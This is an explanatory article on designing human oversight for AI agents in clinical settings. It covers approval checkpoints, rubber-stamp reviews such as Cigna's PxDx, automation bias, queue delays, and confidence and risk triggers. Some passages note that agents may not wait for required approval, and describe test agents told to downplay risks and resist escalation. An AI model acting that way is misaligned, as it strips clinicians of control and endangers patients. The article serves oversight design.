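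Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, is trying a similar arrangement in a model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The model covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. A provider can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays, and a clinician must still make any decision to refuse it.

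The agency pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures. The clinician who has to approve each refusal therefore works for a firm that earns money from refusals. The rule determines where the checkpoint goes, but it doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

Prescribing law is one-sided in the opposite direction, requiring a licensed person to issue a prescription but not to refuse one. If an agent wrongly tells the woman on lisinopril that she doesn't qualify for a renewal, it hasn't prescribed anything, but she may still run out of tablets. A clinic that has only the legally required checkpoints will leave that refusal unreviewed, so it should add its own checkpoint for refusals.

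The same approach suits other actions that can go in two directions. For example, an agent could add an allergy entry on its own but not delete one. The designer has to ask in which direction a mistake would do more harm, and who would notice it.

### What Cigna's doctors signed

A rule that a doctor must make the decision is easy to satisfy on paper. The best-known example, which predates AI agents, is a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum.

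Cigna's PxDx system compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, it flagged the claim for refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors. According to former employees, the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

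At that rate, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. However diligent its doctors were, Cigna would have needed many more of them to make up the difference.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system let it automatically approve claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Cigna has also said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

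The last point is partly fair. These patients had already had their tests, and they stood to lose money. The 1.2 seconds also doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, since a mismatched code may be a good reason not to pay. But the doctor either added nothing, because the codes alone were enough to decide the case, or signed without exercising the medical judgement it needed. In both cases, the signature recorded a review that hadn't happened.

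SB 1120 requires more than a signature. It lists what the professional must consider, including the patient's history, which a doctor who never opens the file can't have considered. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the plan to record which documents the reviewer opened, so an inspector who sees only a name on a refusal can't tell a ten-minute review from a click. A designer can fix this with little work by logging what the reviewer opened and for how long, and by preventing anyone from signing for several patients at once, as the rules for controlled substances already do. The log would have exposed PxDx in its first week, although it won't prove that a reviewer thought about the case.

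### Rules that require only the ability to step in

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains which software counts as a medical device. It doesn't require a clinician to check an AI system's advice. In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with patient information or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

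On the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its logic works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show which of the patient's details it used and which were missing. The agency doesn't think the condition can hold for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. If an alert calls for action within minutes, showing its reasoning therefore doesn't exempt it from regulation. In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

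The condition requires the software to make an explanation available, but doesn't oblige a clinician to read it. The exclusion applies only to software that advises professionals, so an agent that sends an order itself or advises patients directly can't rely on it. Such an agent isn't automatically a medical device, since that depends on what its maker intends it to do, and a separate exclusion covers administrative work such as scheduling and billing. Designers of approval screens can still use the guidance as a starting list of what a reviewer needs to see to give informed approval.

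Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or similar control. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

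A hospital could meet these requirements without anyone approving individual actions. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it has no such clause for medicine. The measures must still be in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, so a provider might conclude that an agent ordering contrast scans needs approval for each order. That conclusion would apply only to that product.

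The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 14 to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on August 2, 2028. Under either date, Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices. A stop button also does little when an action can cause harm quickly. If an agent sends a wrong prescription to the pharmacy at 9:07, stopping the agent at 9:10 prevents the next wrong prescription but doesn't recall the first.

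### The dispute over the prescribing rules

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. The framework is a professional position and does not bind clinics or insurers. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the framework's principle is that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

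The framework appears to let an agent gain authority as evidence accumulates, but other AMA policies from the same year leave less room for this. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In November, the association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced a further policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. Federal law depends on the word "licensed", so this would close the most direct route to an AI prescriber if states followed it. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March went further and asked for model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing. The resolution was a proposal from members, not adopted policy.

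Some proposals would loosen the rules. H.R. 238, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model bill for states.

Their practical argument is that requiring a doctor's approval can delay treatment. Sheppard Mullin reports that Utah's regulators expect automated renewals to help patients keep taking their medicines, get refills to them on time and relieve doctors and pharmacists of routine paperwork. Counts of AI errors don't include patients harmed by waiting for a doctor's approval. For a stable patient on a long-standing dose, the doctor's review may add little beyond the checks software can make.

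Doctors' organisations have an interest in rules that require doctors, and the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, according to a California Senate statement. Apart from that interest, they can argue that a licence makes someone answerable, because a board can suspend a doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly and a patient can sue. Sheppard Mullin notes that the rules on liability and malpractice for AI's part in care decisions aren't fully settled. A law that let an agent prescribe would have to name the person or company that answers for a wrong prescription.

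The case for loosening the rules is strongest for renewals like the lisinopril one, where the decision is narrow and running out of the drug harms the patient. But we still need evidence on how often agents renew drugs they shouldn't, and how often busy doctors do the same. Until a state changes its rules, a clinic there can't collect that evidence by letting an agent prescribe alone, but it can have the agent draft each renewal and count how often the clinician who must sign it changes or rejects the draft.

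## Requiring approval before the action

Under pre-execution authorisation, a person must approve every action of a given kind before the agent takes it. Reviewers can stop a wrong action if they notice the mistake, but correct actions have to wait for approval too. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how many mistakes reviewers catch and how long patients wait.

### From draft to prescription

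In the lisinopril example, the agent finishes its draft at 9:06 and would normally send it a minute later. When authorisation is required, the draft goes into a queue instead. If a nurse practitioner opens it at 9:20 and approves it at 9:22, the system checks the patient's record once more and then sends the draft to the pharmacy.

The draft has to be complete before the nurse practitioner approves it, or the agent could later fill in a dose that nobody had approved. Her screen should show the prescription exactly as the pharmacy will receive it, along with the blood pressure readings, the kidney test and its date, and the patient's answers in the patient's own words. It should also show what the agent couldn't find out, such as whether the patient still takes ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys in combination with lisinopril. Otherwise, the nurse practitioner could mistake a missing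 answer for a reassuring one.

Some consequences don't appear in the action's details. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents, uses a test in which a booking makes the customer forfeit $152, a loss that doesn't appear in the booking or payment details. A person could approve both without learning of the loss, so the proposed system calculates it and requires separate approval. A 90-day prescription renewal can have a similar hidden effect. If the clinic normally checks kidney function when a prescription runs out, approving the renewal also postpones the test by 90 days, and the reviewer needs to see that.

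The approval must then apply only to this prescription. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that ties each approval to the approved content, the current state of the task and an expiry time. If the content or state changes, the approval no longer counts. For example, if someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval can't release the money.

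For the patient on lisinopril, the equivalent would be a new test result. Suppose the pharmacy connection fails at 9:15, and the approved prescription is still waiting at 9:40, when a blood test comes back showing dangerously high potassium. Unless the system checks the record again before sending, the prescription goes out as soon as the connection returns, even though the nurse practitioner would no longer approve it. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), some common agent frameworks don't recheck outside information when an approved action runs, so a clinic should ask its vendor whether its system does. The expiry time is for changes the system can't detect, such as a symptom the patient hasn't reported.

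The clinic also has to decide which changes to the patient's record should cancel an approval. For a prescription renewal, the list probably only needs to include new test results, medicines, allergies and diagnoses. If every new entry cancelled the approval, a note about a flu vaccination would send the prescription back to the queue.

An approval should also work only once. Suppose the agent sends a prescription, gets no reply and sends it again, although the pharmacy received the first attempt. The patient could end up with 180 tablets on one approval for 90. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes a shared record of how often each approval has been used, so that a retry can't reuse the approval. This limits what the agent's software sends, but if a request fails partway through, the software may have no record of whether the pharmacy acted on it. The pharmacy's system therefore has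 to recognise repeated requests to rule out a duplicate, which it can do if each retry carries the same identifying number as the first attempt.

The approval step has to run outside the agent, because an agent told to wait for approval may fail to do so. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) places the checkpoint in separate software between the agent and its tools. This software intercepts the action, shows a person the proposal and its context, and continues according to the person's decision. It can only control actions that pass through it, so the agent must not have its own login to the pharmacy network. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype with a script that approved every request so that the runs could finish. That is reasonable in a software test, but a clinic should remove any such script before going live, because otherwise the workflow would still pause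 at every checkpoint without anyone reviewing the request.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the replies. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

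The doctors in the study caught about one third of the faulty drafts. At that rate, if an agent drafted 1,000 replies and 20 were wrong, reviewers would stop about seven and approve and send the other 13. The study was small, and doctors may take less care in a simulation because no patient can be harmed. But more than one in five of the study's drafts were faulty, whereas reviewers in a clinic would see long runs of correct drafts, which could make it harder to stay alert.

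*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted messages and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. But a doctor can edit a draft without catching its errors, for example by softening the tone and leaving in a wrong dose. Editing also takes up time that the drafts were meant to save. The review found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts gave doctors more editing to do.

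Google tested a more elaborate form of approval with a diagnostic system called g-AMIE, which interviews a patient by text without giving individual medical advice. It then writes a structured note and a message proposing a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor sees both next to the full transcript, edits them if necessary, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 60 scenarios played by actors and 20 reviewing doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience.

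Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The doctors accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. g-AMIE's diagnoses could have been improved more often, since an automated rating found its leading diagnosis correct in only 81.7% of scenarios.

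The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up. This may be because they could check the notes against the transcript on the same screen, whereas correcting a diagnosis meant working through the case again. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the reviewers and the independent raters may have had different purposes in mind for the notes. The study planted no errors, so it doesn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

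The reviewing doctors found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes. They also wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. When the evidence is incomplete, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has to guess, so a clinic's approval screen could let reviewers send the patient a question.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice,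 according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, so the drop in ordinary practice could be quite different.

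Reviewers can also miss what a draft leaves out. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, a clinician might approve an agent's sound prescription without noticing that the agent failed to order the blood test that should go with it.

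In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem may therefore come from checking anyone's finished answer, not just an AI system's. If so, a clinic where a doctor signs off on a nurse's drafts already has some of the same problem.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides evidence that doctors can use AI without following it blindly. In a trial with real patients, notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. But those doctors also saw the patients themselves, while a reviewer approving renewals normally sees only what is on the screen.

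### The warfarin trial

Hospitals were blocking some doctors' orders long before they had AI agents. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues compared two safeguards among nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The ordering software refused the combination for one group, while for the other a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk, as was already normal practice.

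A clinician could get past the refusal only by calling the pharmacy or by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). After 57% of the alerts, clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

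The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had disrupted four patients' treatment. Two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it preventively when they should have. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, and the hospitals went on using the pharmacist's call. The board had originally questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about the patients whose clinicians wouldn't get it.

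Strom and Schinnar say that the trial can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because nobody had worked out how many patients the drug combination injured. The trial also tested doctors' orders, and an agent's orders might be wrong more or less often. A patient still needs treatment after an order is refused, so if a reviewer rejects a renewal, or the approval expires before the prescription goes out, the request should go to a named person with a deadline.

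### Why a reviewer with time to spare still has a queue

Approval also delays the orders that nobody objects to. Suppose one reviewer can decide 30 cases an hour, which is two minutes per case on average, and 24 arrive each hour. The reviewer has time to spare, so one might expect patients to wait only a few minutes. But requests tend to arrive in bunches, and some need much more than two minutes. If arrivals and review times are both random, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is:

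1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 24 arrivals an hour, that is 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or ten minutes. With 29, it is an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

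Going from 24 cases an hour to 29 adds about a fifth to the work but makes the wait six times as long. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing on average. Some patients wait much longer than the average. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, about one in 20 takes more than half an hour at 24 an hour, and more than three hours at 29.

The formula assumes that cases have arrived at the same rate long enough for the queue to reach its usual length. At 29 cases an hour, that would take days of continuous work, so a clinic that clears its queue every evening would have shorter waits than the table shows. A clinic that gets half its requests on Monday morning could have longer waits. In both clinics, waits rise steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out.

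At 29 cases an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average turnaround from 60 minutes to under three. Each reviewer would then be idle about half the time. That idle time keeps the queue short, so a manager who filled it with other work would risk bringing the delays back.

Reviewing less carefully also shortens the queue, with no immediate downside for the clinic. Suppose the reviewer facing 29 cases an hour spends a minute and a half on each instead of two minutes. Capacity rises to 40 an hour, and the average wait falls from 60 minutes to about five and a half. Everyone notices the shorter queue without seeing which test result the reviewer didn't open. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Reviewers are therefore likely to be least careful on the days when the most patients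 depend on their approvals.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

A reviewer who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. Clicking "approve" can become a habit, as it seems to have for the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. Approval without real review may be worse than no approval step if the clinic relies on it and leaves out other protections.

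One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. In the queue calculation, removing five of the 29 cases an hour cuts the average wait from an hour to ten minutes without rushing anyone. Reviewers probably also catch more mistakes when they have fewer cases, but none of the studies above tested this. The clinic still needs some other protection for the actions it stops reviewing.

Clinics can also split the review of AI drafts between nurses and doctors. In *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) suggest that advanced practice nurses review messages and notes first, leaving doctors to deal with medication changes, orders and difficult cases. They call the effort of checking fluent AI drafts a "verification tax" and want clinics to give it protected time. The proposal has no trial results, and they acknowledge that without extra staffing it could just move the burden from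 doctors to nurses.

Showing reviewers better information has more direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and traffic-light colour that three other AI models had given its advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Reviewers who saw such ratings every day might also start trusting a green rating as readily as they had trusted the agent.

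*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI system's output to users doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more. Users also defer more when an output is harder to check. For a renewal, the dated kidney test is therefore more useful than the agent's explanation of why the renewal is safe. Ghafouri's AI reviewers also did best when they could see the data the record system had returned.

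The most demanding remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's answer. For the lisinopril request, the screen would first show the readings, the tests and the patient's answers, and ask whether to renew, change or refuse. Only then would it show the agent's draft, and the reviewer would look again if the draft differed from their decision. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI system, but as part of a framework that still needs testing. Deciding first makes sense given how strongly wrong suggestions affected the radiologists, and it would also give the clinic a record of how often its reviewers and agent disagree.

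An independent judgement takes time, though. Suppose it doubles the review from two minutes to four, and the clinic asks for it in every fifth case. The average review then takes 2.4 minutes, and the reviewer's capacity drops from 30 cases an hour to 25. If 24 cases arrive each hour, the average wait rises from ten minutes to about an hour. A clinic that adds this step without first cutting the number of requests or adding staff will put its reviewers under more pressure to hurry.

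Busy reviewers catch some mistakes and miss many. A clinic shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do better than those in Biro's simulation until it has measured them, for instance with planted errors. But catching even a third of the mistakes is worth a few minutes of a reviewer's time when each one could seriously injure someone.

### Where approval fits and where it does harm

Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo and can wait. Deleting an allergy from a patient's record is a good example because deletions are rare and a reviewer can compare each one with the patient's history. A contrast scan planned for next week can also wait. So can most messages telling a patient that a test result is normal, and the reviewer can check these against the laboratory report.

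Prescription renewals are suitable for prior approval as long as the patient still has tablets. A clinic can make this more likely by having the agent contact patients a week before they run out. The clinic can also sort the approval queue so that patients with the fewest days' supply left come first.

In an emergency, waiting for approval can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. If a patient may be having a stroke, even the average ten-minute wait for approval is too long, so a clinician at the bedside should order the scan directly. A newly reported allergy should also go into the record without waiting for approval. And if a clinic has no reviewer at weekends, a patient who runs out of tablets on Friday evening may miss three days of treatment because nobody is there to approve a refill.

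Requiring approval for low-risk actions can do harm by taking up the reviewer's time. A wrong appointment booking, for example, is usually easy to fix. But if the reviewer who gets 24 prescriptions an hour also has to approve five bookings an hour, each taking as long as a prescription, patients wait an hour for their prescriptions instead of ten minutes.

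## Pausing the agent when it reaches a risk boundary

A trigger is a condition that makes the agent pause partway through a case. Nobody checks a case before it goes out unless it sets off a trigger, so the clinic depends on its triggers to catch the cases that need review. The clinic also has to make sure that a half-finished case is safe while it waits.

### What can trigger a pause

| Trigger | Example for a lisinopril renewal | What it misses |
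|---|---|---|
| **A fixed clinical rule** | The patient is pregnant, or the dose is above the clinic's limit | Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for |
| **Missing or conflicting data** | The last kidney test is three years old, or the patient reports a different dose from the one in her record | Data that is complete and consistent but wrong |
| **Low confidence** | The agent puts the chance that its decision is right below 80% | Mistakes the agent is sure about |
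| **A change in the patient's state** | Her kidney function has fallen sharply since the last test | Changes that nobody has measured |
| **A cap on accumulated actions** | The agent has renewed the drug three times since a clinician last saw her | A serious mistake in the first renewal |
| **A request from a person** | The patient asks for a nurse, or the pharmacist queries the prescription | Problems that neither of them notices |

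Fixed rules are the easiest to test. For example, lisinopril can injure an unborn child, so a rule could require the agent to stop when a patient's record shows a pregnancy, and anyone can check whether it did. Utah's agreements for its prescription renewal pilots also include escalation rules.

Hospital laboratories have long used rules for missing data, conflicts and changes. In a process called autoverification, software releases a blood test result if it passes a set of rules and otherwise holds it for a specialist. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey. The software holds a report if direct bilirubin is higher than total bilirubin, because direct bilirubin is part of the total. It holds a very high potassium result if calcium is unusually low, a pattern that suggests an additive from a collection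 tube has contaminated the sample. It also compares each result with the patient's previous one, and holds a result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, if it has changed by more than 17.9% within 90 days.

A cap instead counts actions that may each look fine. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which an automated check blocks risky commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent asks for approval of each action again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A clinic could likewise require approval of each action after a renewal agent meets several problems in one patient's case, even if it has found a way around each.

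A person's request should stop the agent whether or not the agent agrees. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory approval and interruption as limits on execution that an agent can't bypass. If the agent first decides whether a patient has a good enough reason to speak to a nurse, the patient can't reliably stop it.

Several triggers together pause far more cases than any one alone. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software automatically released 71% of individual results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes. One tube often supplies several tests. If each result had an independent 71% chance of passing, all the results from a tube with five tests would pass only 18% of the time. Ten independent triggers that each stop 3% of renewals would together stop about 26%. A clinic that adds a trigger after every incident could go back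 to reviewing a large share of its cases.

### How many errors a confidence trigger can catch

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 20 of them wrong. It attaches a confidence score to each decision, and the clinic pauses every case below 80%. That stops 100 cases, including 12 of the errors. The other eight errors are among the 900 prescriptions that go out without review, so even an excellent reviewer can't catch them.

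The reviewer won't catch all 12 either. The number of errors that get through is:

errors × (1 − share of errors paused × catch rate)

With a perfect reviewer, that is 20 × (1 − 0.6 × 1), or eight. With a reviewer who catches a third of mistakes, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, it is 20 × (1 − 0.6 × 1/3), or 16.

The trigger is still much better than choosing cases at random, since 100 random cases would include only two errors on average. The reviewer may also find it easier to stay alert when about one in eight cases is wrong, rather than one in 50. But the other eight errors are among the 900 cases that weren't paused, so a clinic has to check a sample of those too to find out what the trigger misses.

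Raising the threshold brings in more of the errors at an increasing price. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Pause if confidence is below | Cases paused | Errors among them | Errors that get through a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 7 | 13 |
| 80% | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 250 | 16 | 4 |
| 95% | 450 | 18 | 2 |

Moving from 80% to 90% requires 150 more reviews and puts four more errors before the reviewer. Moving from 90% to 95% requires another 200 reviews for two more errors. The extra cases also lengthen the reviewer's queue, so everyone whose case is on hold waits longer.

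Laboratories have measured this trade-off on real reports, using rules instead of a confidence score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, compared two sets of rules on 20,996 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals. A panel of experts would have held 1,808 of these reports for review. The stricter rules held about half of the reports, including 1,605 of the 1,808. The looser rules held about a quarter, including 1,366 of the 1,808. Loosening the rules saved 5,117 reviews but let through 239 more reports that the experts would have held, or one for every 21 reviews saved. Not all of the 239 were errors, since the experts would also have held some correct results for a closer look. Even under the looser rules, the experts would have released three in four of the reports that the software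 held.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Beijing laboratory that automatically released results for 75.2% of 57,488 thyroid specimens over three months. After some tuning, the share rose to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6. In an earlier trial run, senior technologists rechecked 151 of 4,540 released reports and found none that the software should have held. With a sample that small, the true share of reports that should have been held could still be as high as about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540. The rules also did not consider pregnancy or the patient's medicines, which both affect thyroid results.

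Reviewers often discover gaps of this kind only once a system is running. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, had laboratory staff give a reason when they changed a report after the software had checked it. Of 47 reasons, 18 were missing rules and 15 were badly set limits. For example, levels of the hormone cortisol vary over the day, but no rule covered when the sample was taken. If staff correct a report that the rules had passed, the system stops releasing that test automatically until the test has a new run of correct reports. Jin and colleagues count over 3.5 million automatic reports since 2019 without a clinical complaint. But doctors and patients can complain only about errors they notice, so some of those reports were probably wrong.

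### When the agent is confident and wrong

The confidence threshold is reliable only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A clinic can check this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. Out of 200 renewals made with 95% confidence, about ten should be wrong. If reviewers find 30 errors, the agent is overconfident.

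A confidence trigger's usefulness depends mainly on how well the scores separate the agent's right decisions from its wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that separation. An agent that gets 98% of renewals right and reports 98% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would pause either all of its cases or none. An overconfident agent can still be useful if its wrong decisions usually get lower scores than its right ones, because the clinic can raise the threshold.

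No practical confidence threshold will catch mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. If the agent assigned 99% confidence to the eight errors that got through in the example, a threshold high enough to stop them would also stop most of the correct renewals. Such mistakes are likely when the data is wrong. In the earlier example, the patient's record wrongly lists spironolactone as stopped, but her medicine list looks complete, so nothing in it would lower the agent's confidence in renewing her lisinopril. A rule that compares the list with the pharmacy's dispensing records could catch the mistake, but a better confidence score for the renewal probably wouldn't.

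Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents play nurses, doctors and specialists and check a case in up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence in that rating from 0 to 1, and recommends whether to pass the case up. The system can also request a human, and it tended to do so when the agents' stated confidence was higher. Most confidence scores above 0.90 belonged to cases that the agents had rated as high or critical risk.

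The agents were confident that these cases were dangerous, which is a good reason to involve a person. A clinic that paused agents only when their confidence was low would have let many of those cases continue. A clinic needs separate triggers for risk and confidence, so that a high-risk case stops however sure the agent is.

Kim and colleagues' finding shows when the system asked for help, but not whether it asked in the right cases. Six doctors who judged it on 20 triage scenarios agreed moderately well on whether human oversight had been necessary, but hardly at all on how appropriate the system's recommendations were. Adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to only 60%.

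The design lets an agent in a higher tier reject a case and send it back down, which would be risky in a clinic. When the researchers instructed some agents to play down risks and resist escalating, the system's safety scores fell, though less than those of rival systems. If a trigger requests a person, no other agent should be able to cancel that request.

### Whether someone could watch and interrupt instead

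A person who follows an agent's work can stop it for reasons that no rule covers. Many programmers supervise agents this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve each action. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

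Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops).

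The August article on Claude Code's automated check gives more reason to doubt step-by-step approval. Users approved 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But the drop in refusals during a session fits the worry that approving becomes a habit.

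These results may not carry over to a clinic. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and review it before releasing it, but a doctor can't test a prescription this way, and checking one takes much the same expertise as writing it. Anthropic makes this point itself and suggests that people in such fields may move away from approvals more slowly or in a different way. It also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

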